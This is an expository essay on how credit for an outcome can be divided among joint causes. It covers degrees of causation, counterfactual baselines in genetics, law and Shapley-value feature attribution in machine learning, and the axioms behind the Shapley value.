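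They do not say that the drunkenness caused the crash "more" than the rain did. They compare causing to writing a book. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote *Good Omens* together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored it more, but one of them may have contributed more to writing it.

A game of chance shows how far the measures differ. You win a prize only if you roll a six and toss heads, and you do both. Your chance of winning was 1/2 given only the six and 1/6 given only the heads, but you could not have won without both.

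| Measure | Six | Heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of necessity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Degree of sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Beebee and Kaiserman | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the last two rows contain shares of a whole, because their formulas divide by a total. Nothing in the game requires this division. Braham and van Hees divide because they want a number that describes each person's share. Beebee and Kaiserman divide to compare how close each event came to being sufficient, but the undivided probabilities already show which came closer. So even if everyone agreed that sufficiency is the right way to rank the six and the heads, it would not follow that the six deserves three quarters of the prize.

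The weekend example doesn't involve probabilities, but we can adapt Beebee and Kaiserman's formula by using stand-alone values instead. The coast then gets 6 of the 9, or 2/3, and the friend gets 3. Counting sufficient sets gave the coast 5 and the friend 4. Both methods give the coast more credit, but they differ on k.

Beebee and Kaiserman's shares can also depend on facts remote from the action. Tightening a screw on a tank contributes little to the threat the tank poses if anyone could have done it and others would have checked it, but it may contribute a great deal if the only specialist who could have done it happened to notice the loose screw. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that degrees of contribution can't support a neat moral line between soldiers and civilians, or even between people who tighten screws and people who drive munitions to the front.

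### Cutting out the middleman

Beebee later joined Baron and colleagues in arguing that we should give up degrees of causation altogether. Besides necessity and sufficiency, they list measures based on how close a cause was to its effect in time, how much energy or other conserved quantity it passed on, how many separate causings it took part in, how many possible situations it would produce the effect in, and how strong its power to produce it was. Each measure relies on something we can describe without mentioning degrees of causation.

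Their main target is what they call the Practice Argument:

1. Some practice, such as blaming one person more than another for a harm, is reasonable.
2. It is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees.
3. So causation comes in degrees.

Baron and colleagues accept the first premise and reject the second. In one of their examples, three bullies torment a victim. X is the ringleader, Y joins in only if X goads him, and Z joins in only if X or Y does. Suppose X is the most to blame. A believer in degrees of causation will say that this is because X was more of a cause, and that X was more of a cause because the bullying depended more on X than on the others. But if so, that greater dependence can justify the extra blame directly. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman". They can use the same argument against any theory of degrees, since every such theory must say what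 the degrees consist in.

Sometimes the degree of negligence is a better basis for blame than any measure of causation. Suppose a company goes bankrupt after one director loses it a million dollars through mild negligence of a kind common among directors, and another loses it a hundred thousand through outrageous negligence. If we think the second director is more liable, it is because that director was more negligent.

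Baron and colleagues see that this argument proves less than they want. If causation itself turned out to consist in counterfactual dependence, we could do without it in the same way, but few people would conclude that nothing causes anything. The argument shows only that we can do without degrees of causation. To argue that we should, they use the example of their own paper, for which one author had the idea, another put in the most hours and another wrote the most words. The author with the idea scores highest on necessity, and the one who put in the most hours perhaps scores highest on sufficiency. The others may owe the most gratitude to the author with the idea, and also expect her to do the rewriting because she has done so little of the work. A single score for her contribution could not justify both the gratitude and the expectation.

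This is a strong argument against using a single score to answer every question about who contributed more. It doesn't count against a score that is designed for one purpose and used only for that purpose.

### Whether the measures can be combined

A defender might accept that contribution has several dimensions and try to combine them into one verdict. Baron and colleagues reply with what they call the Argument from Aggregation. It has two premises about what degrees of causation would have to be like, one about whether that is possible, and a conclusion that follows in two steps:

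- A1. Overall degrees of causation must put all the causes of an effect into a single ranking.
- A2. Whether one thing is overall no less a cause than another depends on many dimensions.
- A3. No way of combining the dimensions into a ranking meets all the conditions that it should.
- A4. So, by A2 and A3, there is no such ranking.
- C. So, by A1 and A4, there are no degrees of causation.

They defend A1 by arguing that if degrees of causation are to be used to decide who is most responsible, the ranking must cover every pair of causes and contain no cycles. They support A2 by comparing "more of a cause" with "healthier", since a person can have better blood pressure than someone else but worse cholesterol.

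A3 rests on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences. Baron and colleagues replace the voters with dimensions of causation. A method of combining the rankings on each dimension should meet four conditions. It should work for any pattern of rankings. If cause X is ahead of cause Y on every dimension, X should be ahead overall. The overall order of X and Y should depend only on how those two rank on each dimension, not on any third cause. No single dimension should always decide the result. Arrow showed that no method can meet all four conditions and always produce a ranking.

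Majority rule across several measures can fail to put any author first. Suppose three authors rank in the order P, Q, R for ideas, Q, R, P for hours, and R, P, Q for words. Then P beats Q on two of the three measures, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

The argument has gaps, however. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three things to rank. With just the coast and the friend, we can satisfy all four conditions by letting the majority of dimensions decide and allowing ties. The theorem also assumes that we know only the order on each dimension. But hours, words and probabilities are numbers, and if we put them on a common scale, we can weight them and add them up. The sum always produces a ranking, and the order of any two authors depends only on their own scores.

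To combine the measures into an overall ranking, someone has to choose how to weight them. One author may come first if an hour of checking references counts for as much as fifty words of argument, and another if it counts for half as much. None of the measures determines how much the others should count, so the ranking would be no more privileged than the weights.

A1 also faces a difficulty. If responsibility has several dimensions, Arrow's theorem seems to threaten rankings of responsibility too. Baron and colleagues answer that we don't usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. But moral responsibility alone seems to depend on several things, and Braham and van Hees list initiative, authority and voluntariness among them. If we can accept an incomplete ranking of moral responsibility, it is unclear why degrees of causation must supply a complete one.

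### Defending degrees without a single measure

Demirtas replies that conflicts of the kind Sartorio raises are common in philosophy. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, but hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. Nor does anyone deny that causation exists because theories of it differ on whether failing to act can be a cause. He adds that giving up degrees of causation would be a loss, because historians, doctors and courts all seem to rely on them.

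The comparison shows that Sartorio's conclusion doesn't follow from the conflict alone. But utilitarians and Kantians each give reasons for thinking the other side wrong. Demirtas, by contrast, argues that some ranking of causes is correct but defends no particular measure, so he gives us no reason to think that necessity or sufficiency is the correct one. His argument also doesn't require degrees of causal contribution to add up to a whole.

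He does offer an example against the claim that jointly necessary causes must contribute equally. A tank needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven, Timmy pours in three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions were necessary and neither was sufficient, but Suzy seems to have contributed more. The example is persuasive if the effect is the water in the tank, which we can trace to its sources like bricks in a wall. If the effect is that the tank reached the ten-gallon mark, the case is more like that of the two lightning bolts, and Northcott would say that neither contribution was larger.

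Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, attacks a different part of Sartorio's case. Sartorio's conclusion that causation doesn't come in degrees is easier to accept if she can explain why it seems to. Goh argues that Sartorio's explanations don't cover most of the cases where it does. According to Illari and colleagues, Goh also defends the view that different kinds of causal contribution may be impossible to compare with one another. Causation would then still come in degrees, but they would give at most an incomplete ranking. We could say that Suzy contributed more than Timmy but be unable to compare the bullet with the boulder.

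Kaiserman is a pluralist about the measures. Baron and colleagues quote his view that, apart from their uses, "none of these measures is any 'better' than the others". He and Beebee had replied similarly to Sartorio that there may be several coherent notions of degree, and that when they conflict, there may be no answer to who is more responsible. Pluralists can accept measures that yield shares, including Beebee and Kaiserman's own, as long as they don't treat any one set of shares as the only correct one.

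Baron and colleagues object to the label "causation". They ask why closeness in time should count as a degree of causation if causation is one thing, such as raising the probability of an effect. And if every measure has its own kind of causation, there must be far more kinds than the two (making a difference and producing) that pluralists about causation usually accept. Their complaint about the word is fair, but both sides agree that there are many measures and that none is best apart from a purpose, which is what matters for dividing credit.

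### Choosing a measure by its job

If a purpose can determine which measure to use, the most important purpose to consider is assigning moral responsibility. One reason to think it favours sufficiency is that people who were all necessary to a harm are not always equally to blame. Suppose Suzy pours seven gallons of poison into a reservoir and Timmy pours three, and it takes ten gallons to do any harm. We might blame Suzy more than Timmy. Degrees of necessity can't reflect this difference, since both were strictly necessary, but degrees of sufficiency can, because Suzy's seven gallons came closer to being enough.

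The other reason is that wrongdoers should not be able to reduce their blame by involving more people. If one bullet is enough to kill, each extra shooter makes every shot less necessary but no less sufficient. Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy" to assume that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

This is a better answer to Sartorio than pointing to disagreements elsewhere in philosophy, because it gives a reason for preferring one measure. But the reason holds only for this purpose. Someone who wants to prevent the next killing should look for necessary causes, since removing any one of them is sure to prevent it.

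The second reason also rules out dividing credit into shares. If the credits must add up to a fixed total, adding another equal cause makes each credit smaller. With ten shooters, each shot has a degree of sufficiency of 1, and the degrees add up to 10. A measure that keeps blame from being diluted can rank people, and can even give each person's degree of responsibility, but it can't divide a fixed total, such as the weekend's 9, among them.

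### What people's judgements track

Baron and colleagues suggested that when people in experiments give a cause a middling score, they may just be unsure whether it was a cause. They cited experiments by O'Neill and others in which middling scores went with low confidence. Illari and colleagues reply that in the same research people also gave low scores to causes they were sure about. In one experiment, participants read about businesses whose waste contaminated a site. When there were more businesses, participants rated each one as less of a cause, but their confidence did not fall. Some were completely confident that a business was a weak cause.

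Judgements also vary in regular ways. Illari and colleagues describe research on the game with the die and the coin, in which people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads when both are needed to win. When either result alone would have won the prize and both occurred, people instead rate the heads, the more probable result, as more of a cause. We can make sense of this reversal using both of Sartorio's measures. When both results are needed, each is strictly necessary, but the six is closer to being sufficient. When either is enough, both are sufficient, but the heads is closer to being necessary, because the chance of winning would have been 1/6 without it and 1/2 without the six. People's ratings therefore do not follow either measure in both cases.

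People's ordinary causal ratings also don't follow the rule against dilution. In studies of team contests where one high score was enough to win, participants gave each high scorer less causal credit when three people scored highly than when only one did. A model of how close each person came to being decisive predicted the ratings well. A defender of the moral argument for sufficiency therefore can't support it by appealing to how people ordinarily rate causes. The argument could still be right, because people may be wrong about blame or may separate it from causal credit.

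Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility, but they defend degrees of causation as useful. They discuss a map of the causes of obesity with 108 factors and about 300 links, and nobody could act on all of them at once. A method that one of them helped to develop separately measures how much exercise or a meal changed the probability, timing and severity of one person's episode of low blood sugar. Someone can use the effects on timing to delay the next episode, or the effects on severity to make it milder. For either purpose, they only need to know which cause had the larger effect of that kind, and the effects need not add up to the whole episode.

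## Fixing the answer with a counterfactual baseline

Measures of causal contribution often disagree because they compare the actual case with different alternatives. Sartorio's black beans looked essential when the alternative was an empty pot and dispensable when it was a pot of red beans. One reply to the sceptic is to settle the alternative first. On this view, an ingredient's credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so the coast gets 8 if the friend was going to visit anyway. Charity evaluators reason similarly when they ask what a donation changed.

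This reply gives a privileged allocation only if something other than our own choice picks out the baseline, and that baseline leaves only one way to divide the value.

### One Jane, two populations

Sober used a table of three genotypes and three environments to show how much depends on the baseline. The same person, Jane, owes nothing to her genes in one population and nothing to her environment in another. The heights below, in centimetres, are hypothetical but give the same result. Jane has genotype G2, grew up in environment E2 and is 170 cm tall.

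| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| G2 | 150 | 170 (Jane) | 170 |
| G3 | 130 | 150 | 150 |

Suppose that everyone in Jane's village has G1 or G2 and grew up in E1 or E2. With G1 she would still be 170 cm tall, but in E1 she would be only 150. Now suppose that everyone in her extended family has G2 or G3 and grew up in E2 or E3. In E3 she would still be 170, but with G3 she would be only 150. If the four combinations in each group are equally common, the average height is 160 in both. Jane is then 10 cm above average in each group, but the difference is due entirely to her environment when she is compared with her village and entirely to her genes when she is compared with her family.

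The effects in this table are perfectly additive. Moving from E1 to E2 adds 20 cm with every genotype, and moving from G3 to G2 adds 20 cm in every environment. So the choice of baseline matters even when there is no surplus to divide.

A defender of baselines can accept all this, because a quantity can be relative and still real. A train passenger's speed, for example, is zero relative to the carriage and 100 km/h relative to the track. But someone who asks how much of Jane's height is due to her genes has usually not named a comparison group. The answer is 20 cm compared with her relatives and nothing compared with her neighbours. Both figures are correct, but neither is privileged unless its comparison group is the right one to use.

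### What would have replaced a missing cause

Sober's discussion of forces shows why it is hard to find the right baseline by asking what would have happened without the ingredient, though this is the obvious method. Suppose again that gravity accelerates a particle at 3 metres per second squared and electricity adds 2. Electricity's contribution equals the difference it made only if gravity would otherwise have acted alone, but a third force might have acted in electricity's absence. Perhaps the physicist wanted an acceleration of 5 and would have left the electric field off only if a magnet could supply the missing 2. The particle would then have accelerated at 5 without electricity, so electricity made no difference even though it contributed 2.

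Philosophers call this kind of reasoning backtracking. We suppose that something was absent, work back to what would have led to its absence, and then work forward to what else would have changed. The alternative is to suppose that it was absent but everything earlier stayed the same. For the particle, we have a good reason not to backtrack when asking what electricity contributed, because a law gives the electrical force separately and we can check which difference matches it.

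The weekend has no such law. If the friend had not come, the friend might have been ill, and the person might have stayed at home and worried. Or the person might have taken a sister to the coast instead. Without backtracking, the friend vanishes from the passenger seat and the weekend is worth 2. All three are reasonable accounts of what would otherwise have happened.

### The weekend from other starting points

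Even if we use only the four original values, the starting point affects how the ingredients seem to interact. If we start with neither, adding the coast gains 2, adding the friend gains 1 and adding both gains 9, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate gains. If we start with both, removing the coast loses 8, removing the friend loses 7 and removing both loses 9, which is 6 less than the sum of the separate losses. The interaction changes from +6 to −6 because removing either ingredient loses the same 6 units, so the separate losses count them twice.

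That reversal depends on how we record losses. If we write them as negative gains, −9 is 6 more than −15, and the interaction is +6 again. But the sign still changes if the baseline contains just one of the ingredients. Suppose the person starts from a trip to the coast alone, worth 2. Giving up the coast changes the value by −2 and inviting the friend changes it by +7, a total of +5. Doing both leaves a visit at home, worth 1, which is a change of −1. This is 6 less than +5, so the interaction is −6.

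The alternative to an ingredient can also be a substitute rather than its absence. Suppose a dull colleague will come if the friend doesn't, and a weekend with the colleague is worth −2 at home and −1 at the coast. Or suppose another friend, just as good company, would have come instead. In either case, the baseline is now a weekend at home with the replacement.

| Who comes if the friend doesn't | Coast adds | Friend adds | Both add | Surplus | Credits if they split the surplus equally |
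|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | coast 5, friend 4 |
| Dull colleague | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 | coast 4.5, friend 6.5 |
| Equally good friend | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | coast 8, friend 0 |

With the colleague as the alternative, there are 11 units to divide instead of 9, because we are comparing the weekend with something worse than doing nothing. The friend also overtakes the coast. But the surplus of 7 is as hard to divide as the original 6 was, and the coast could still get anything from 1 to 8.

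When the alternative is the equally good friend, the reply works as its defenders hope. The friend then makes no difference at home or at the coast, so there is no surplus and the coast gets all 8. In general, a baseline is enough to fix the division when only one ingredient's departure from it changes the value, or when the differences the ingredients make separately add up to the total difference. Otherwise it determines the value function but not k.

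*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a simple example of both situations. A model multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1, so its output is 1. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and two standard methods give each input a credit of 1/2. If the baseline sets the first input to 1 and the second to 0, only the second has changed, so it gets the full credit of 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid because they answer different questions. But the second answer follows from the baseline alone, while the first also requires a rule that treats the inputs equally.

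### What it means for a model's input to be absent

The choice of baseline is a practical problem in machine learning, where people want to know which inputs led a model to a particular output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, age and employment history and return a score. To divide that score among the inputs with the Shapley value, an analyst needs to know v(S), the score when only the inputs in S are present, for every set S of inputs. But the model needs every input to run, so the analyst has to substitute something for the missing ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes the choice of substitute as a modelling decision and not just numerical approximation, because different substitutes can define different value functions.

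One option is to replace the actual value of each absent input with a fixed reference value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) mentions zeros and averages among the references researchers have used. An input that already equals its reference gets no credit, so if the reference is an average applicant, age gets no credit when an applicant is exactly average age.

Analysts can also draw values for the absent inputs at random from the data, independently of the inputs that are present, and average the resulting scores. Here an input is absent when another person's value has replaced the applicant's. This can create combinations that no real applicant has, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

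Or they can draw the absent inputs conditionally, using only cases that match the inputs that are present. We then treat an absent input as a value we don't know but can still guess from the others. If we know that an applicant has worked for 30 years, we won't guess that the applicant is 19. *RelShap* (2026) notes that independent draws assume little but can break the dependencies between inputs, while conditional draws aim to preserve those dependencies but can introduce estimation error.

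An example from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, shows how much the choice can matter. A model returns 1 if two inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In half of all cases both inputs are 1, and in the other half both are 0. Let the inputs be having a job and having a bank account, and let the applicant have both. The value function then depends on where the absent inputs get their values:

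| Source of the absent inputs | Neither present | Job only | Account only | Both present | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One random applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A separate random applicant for each input | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Applicants who match the inputs present | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Sundararajan and Najmi used the example to show that even the total to be divided can depend on how absent inputs are filled in. It is 0.5 if one random applicant supplies both absent inputs, but 0.75 if a separate applicant supplies each. The surplus can even change sign. It is positive if absent inputs are set to 0, because a job and an account are then worthless without each other. If absent inputs come from matching applicants, the surplus is negative, because everyone with a job also has an account and so either one is as good as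 both. The model, the applicant and the population are the same in every row.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent draws are the right choice. They agree that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the distribution of the others, so we should not condition on the value we set. In one of their examples, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two are always equal in the data. When both are 1, conditional draws give half the credit to the ignored input, and independent draws give it none.

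Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real dataset. Their linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional draws gave those seven credit too. They warn that this could mislead someone checking whether a model uses a feature it should not.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) argues for conditional draws. It proves that only conditional draws make a model's outputs for partial information consistent with the true distribution of the data. If the model makes the best possible prediction from all the inputs, the conditional average of its outputs is the best possible prediction from some of them. Conditional draws suit someone who wants to know how much information an input carries. An input that the model ignores can carry a great deal if it always equals one that the model uses. The paper says that other methods may be better for understanding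 how the model calculates its output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested independent and conditional draws on two tasks. In the first, they ranked loan applicants' inputs by credit and changed the highest-ranked ones to their average values. This lowered the model's predicted risk of default much more when the ranking came from independent draws. In the second, they used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional draws put more of those 40 genes near the top. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether we want to explain the model or the world it describes. Their tests are good evidence about which rankings are useful for which task, but they did not test whether any input received its correct share, such as whether one gene deserves exactly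 twice as much credit as another.

### Facts, norms and conventions

Facts sometimes favour a baseline. If the friend had already bought a train ticket, a weekend without the friend was never a serious possibility. But the facts about what would have happened without each ingredient may not supply a single baseline for dividing the whole. Suppose that without the coast the person would certainly have seen the friend at home, and that without the friend the person would certainly have gone to the coast alone. These facts give only the loss from removing each ingredient, and the two losses add up to more than 9. To divide the 9, we need one baseline for both ingredients, and these facts don't determine whether to start from the visit at home, the solitary trip or an empty weekend.

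We can use norms to choose a baseline when the facts don't determine one. Luo and colleagues discuss *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a case in which a person developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 per cent, so it accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the combined risk. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk". We could understand this as treating the background exposure as part of the normal state of affairs, for which no defendant has to answer. There are reasons for holding employers to this baseline, so it is more than a convention, but they are reasons about who should pay. Someone could accept them and still believe that the background exposure was the more likely cause of the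 disease.

A practical aim can also determine the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant should use a baseline with the same age, so that credit goes only to things the applicant can change. They acknowledge that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than the others, and offer averaging over many as an alternative. Averaging may make the result less sensitive to any one baseline, but someone still has to decide which baselines to include and how to weight them.

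When neither facts nor aims settle the baseline, people fall back on conventions, such as replacing missing values with zeros. There might be reason to prefer one convention if it clearly helped people more than the alternatives. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent inputs. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. None of the versions improved their objective performance, although explanations made them more confident. No version did best on all the numerical measures of quality. Usefulness therefore did not single out a baseline in this study, though it might in other kinds of work.

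### Agreeing on the baseline and still disagreeing about shares

Agreeing on a baseline does not always settle how to divide the surplus. Luo and colleagues consider a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. The natural baseline is the same worker with neither exposure. They start from the worker's causal type, which specifies whether the worker would have developed cancer under each of the four combinations of exposures. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, there are five possible types: the cancer required both exposures, required only smoking, required only asbestos, would have followed from either exposure alone, or would have occurred without either.

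In the main version of the framework, a cause that was solely responsible gets 100 per cent. If the cancer required both exposures, or if either would have been enough, each gets 50 per cent. If it would have occurred without either exposure, neither gets any. Nobody can observe the worker's type, so Luo and colleagues average these shares, weighting each type by its probability given the two exposures and the cancer. They call the result each factor's average causal responsibility.

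To calculate it from population data, they assume that neither exposure affects the other, and that neither ever prevents a cancer. They also assume that there is no confounding, meaning that people with different exposures would have had the same risks under the same conditions, at least after allowing for other measured factors. They use nearly the same lung cancer risks as *A Tutorial on Interaction*: 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 with smoking alone, 0.67 with asbestos alone and 4.51 with both. Smoking's responsibility is

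(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) ≈ 51.8 per cent.

Asbestos gets 45.6 per cent, and the remaining 2.7 per cent goes to background causes.

The four risks don't determine exactly how common each causal type is. Among people with both exposures and cancer, between 67 and 79 per cent needed both exposures to fall ill. Under the 50 per cent rule, this uncertainty doesn't affect how much credit each exposure gets. Suppose either exposure would have been enough for one more person than we thought. To keep the four risks the same, there must also be one more person who needed both, one fewer who needed only smoking and one fewer who needed only asbestos. Smoking then loses one whole case and gains two halves, so its total doesn't change.

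The formula gives each factor its separate effect plus half of the surplus. Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk, and half of the surplus of 3.01 brings its total to about 2.34, which is 51.8 per cent of 4.51. In the weekend example, this division would set k to 1/2. Luo and colleagues assume the equal split on grounds of symmetry and fairness, rather than deriving it from the data, and then show what happens under other rules.

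| Rule for dividing responsibility | Smoking (%) | Asbestos (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 51.8 | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| More to background causes | 32.6 | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| More to smoking | 61.2–62.4 | 35.2–36.5 | 2.4 |
| More to the workplace | 40.2–41.4 | 56.2–57.4 | 2.4 |

The last two rules give ranges because the uncertainty about causal types no longer cancels out. The workplace rule, for example, assigns 60 per cent to asbestos and 40 per cent to smoking when the cancer required both. It might suit a court that considers negligent exposure of workers more blameworthy than smoking. Asbestos bears more responsibility than smoking under this rule but less under the other three, although all four use the same data and baseline. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to people with legal or other relevant expertise.

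The choice of rule matters less when one cause would produce most of the risk on its own. Luo and colleagues also tried a hypothetical risk of 4 per cent for asbestos alone, leaving the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then received a larger share of responsibility than smoking under all four rules, though that share still ranged from about 45 to 88 per cent.

More evidence about the worker would not remove the need for a rule. If we learned for certain that this cancer required both exposures, we would know that the worker would have stayed healthy without one or both of them. But as with Northcott's two bolts of lightning, that would not determine how to divide responsibility between smoking and asbestos.

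## Axioms that single out one division

Luo and colleagues assumed an equal split when a cancer needed both smoking and asbestos, giving each half the responsibility. Shapley's method also gives equal halves, but derives them from a few general conditions, called axioms, that a division of credit should meet in every case. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule meets them all. Whether that makes the division privileged depends on whether someone can reasonably reject one of the axioms.

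### Deriving the credits of 5 and 4

We can write the weekend's value function as the sum of three simpler ones. One is worth 2 whenever the plan includes the coast, another is worth 1 whenever it includes the friend, and the last is worth 6 only when it includes both.

| Plan | Coast part | Friend part | Joint part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
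| Friend | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Efficiency requires the two credits to add up to 9, which leaves one number open.

Additivity lets us divide each part separately and then add the results. Efficiency applies to each part, so the shares must total 2 in the first, 1 in the second and 6 in the third.

The null-player axiom says that an ingredient that adds nothing to any set gets no credit. The friend adds nothing in the coast part, so the coast gets all of the 2, and likewise the friend gets all of the 1. The coast now has 2 + 6k and the friend has 1 + 6(1 − k). This is the formula we started with, but the range of divisions is wider because none of these axioms keeps k between 0 and 1. For example, setting k to 2 satisfies all three axioms but gives the coast 14 and the friend −5.

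Symmetry requires the two ingredients to split the joint part equally, because each adds 0 on its own and 6 when the other is already there. Each gets 3 from it, which brings the coast's total to 5 and the friend's to 4.

Symmetry is therefore the only axiom that determines how the 6 is divided, but it does so only in combination with additivity. Symmetry doesn't apply to the coast and the friend in the weekend as a whole, because the coast is worth 2 alone and the friend 1, so they aren't interchangeable. Additivity isolates a part of the weekend in which they are. It also means the coast can't get more of the surplus for being worth more alone, since the division of the joint part can't depend on the other two parts.

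### The general rule, and a proof without additivity

The same method works for any number of ingredients. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, uses the fact that we can break any value function into parts, one for each set R of ingredients, where each part is worth some amount c(R) if all of R is present and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value divides each c(R) equally among the members of R:

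credit of i = sum of c(R)/|R| over all sets R that contain i,

where |R| is the number of ingredients in R. A more common formula gives the same result. As Serrano states it, for n ingredients,

credit of i = sum over all sets S containing i of [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the other members of S come before i. For the coast, the fraction is ½ for each of the two sets, so its credit is ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5.

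Serrano finds it surprising that the axioms produce this average, since none of them, except perhaps the null-player axiom, refers to what an ingredient adds to a group. He also thinks additivity has the least moral content of the four and is mainly a mathematical convenience. This is a weakness in the proof, which relies on additivity to apply symmetry to the surplus.

Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that an ingredient's credit not fall if the amount it adds to every set rises or stays the same. An ingredient that adds the same amounts under two value functions therefore gets the same credit under both. Strong monotonicity is easier to defend as a principle of fairness, since a worker who becomes more useful to every possible team should not take a pay cut.

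The argument can be applied to the weekend by comparing it with another on which the coast alone and the friend alone are worth 2 each, and both together are worth 10. The coast and the friend are interchangeable on this second weekend, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 5. The coast adds 2 alone and 8 to the friend's visit on both weekends, so it must also get 5 on the original one. Efficiency then leaves 4 for the friend.

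Young's theorem is a reply to people who object only to additivity, but not to someone who rejects symmetry. A rule that always gives the coast 70 per cent of the surplus is also efficient and strongly monotonic, and under it the coast receives 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2.

Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, report another set of axioms that leads to the Shapley value. It replaces symmetry and the null-player axiom with two conditions that look weaker, but one of them still requires equal credit for certain pairs of participants. Several proofs of the same result make it less likely that the result depends on a technical quirk, but they are poor evidence for equal treatment if each assumes some form of it.

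### Rules that break one axiom

Each of the four original axioms excludes some rule that people might actually want to use.

| Rule | Coast | Friend | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 | None |
| Equal shares of the whole | 4.5 | 4.5 | Null player |
| In proportion to stand-alone values | 6 | 3 | Additivity |
| Surplus divided 2 to 1 by fixed weights | 6 | 3 | Symmetry |
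| Removal losses | 8 | 7 | Efficiency |

Equal division gives credit even to an ingredient that does nothing. If the person also packs a red suitcase whose colour makes no difference to any plan, the coast, the friend and the colour get 3 each. Tijs and Driessen point out that equal division can also leave participants worse off than they would be alone. If the coast were worth 6 by itself and everything else stayed the same, an equal split with the friend would still give it only 4.5.

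Proportional division avoids both problems here, but the result depends on whether we divide the value all at once or in stages. Suppose the weekend's value comes from two separate days. On Saturday the coast alone is worth 2, the friend alone 0 and both together 7. On Sunday the corresponding values are 0, 1 and 2. The two days' values add up to those of the original weekend. Dividing each day proportionally gives all of Saturday's 7 to the coast and all of Sunday's 2 to the friend, but dividing the whole weekend proportionally gives the coast 6 and the friend 3. The Shapley value gives the coast 5 and the friend 4 either way.

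Both rules also violate Young's principle. Suppose the friend becomes better company at home, so that a visit is worth 4 and the joint weekend is worth 12. The coast still adds 2 alone and 8 to the visit, but its credit rises from 4.5 to 6 under equal division and falls from 6 to 4 under proportional division. This looks like a defect in equal division, since the coast gains credit from an improvement it had no part in. The case against proportional division is weaker. Business partners often agree to share profits in proportion to what each brings in, and a partner who brings in the same amount as before can expect a smaller fraction when another brings in more.

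Economists also use the core, which need not single out one division. It is the set of divisions of the whole that give every group at least what it is worth by itself, so no group has a reason to leave. In the weekend example, the coast can get anything from 2 to 8. The core can also be empty. In Serrano's example, any two of three voters can form a majority and take a prize of 1, so however the prize is divided, some pair gets less than 1 and could do better on its own.

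When an ingredient never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points, as Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*. The weekend is one of these cases, and its Shapley value of 5 is midway between the extremes of 2 and 8. Choosing the midpoint means giving the two extremes equal weight, which nobody who favours one ingredient needs to accept. In some other cases the value falls outside the core. In the example of the three gloves, the left glove's owner and either of the others get 5/6 between them, although they could leave and sell a pair for 1.

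Tijs and Driessen conclude that theory can't identify one method as best for every case. They compare choosing a method to choosing a statistical test, where people have to decide which properties matter most for the case in hand. This is reasonable advice for people sharing a bill, but applying it to the question of which ingredient produced the value means accepting most of the sceptic's position.

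### Unequal weights and the case for symmetry

Shapley also considered weighted versions of his value. Each ingredient has a weight, and the members of a set R divide c(R) in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If the coast has weight 2 and the friend has weight 1, the coast gets 2 + 4 = 6 and the friend gets 1 + 2 = 3. Fixed weights keep additivity but break symmetry. Proportional division gave the same numbers, but it breaks additivity because its weights come from the value function and change from case to case.

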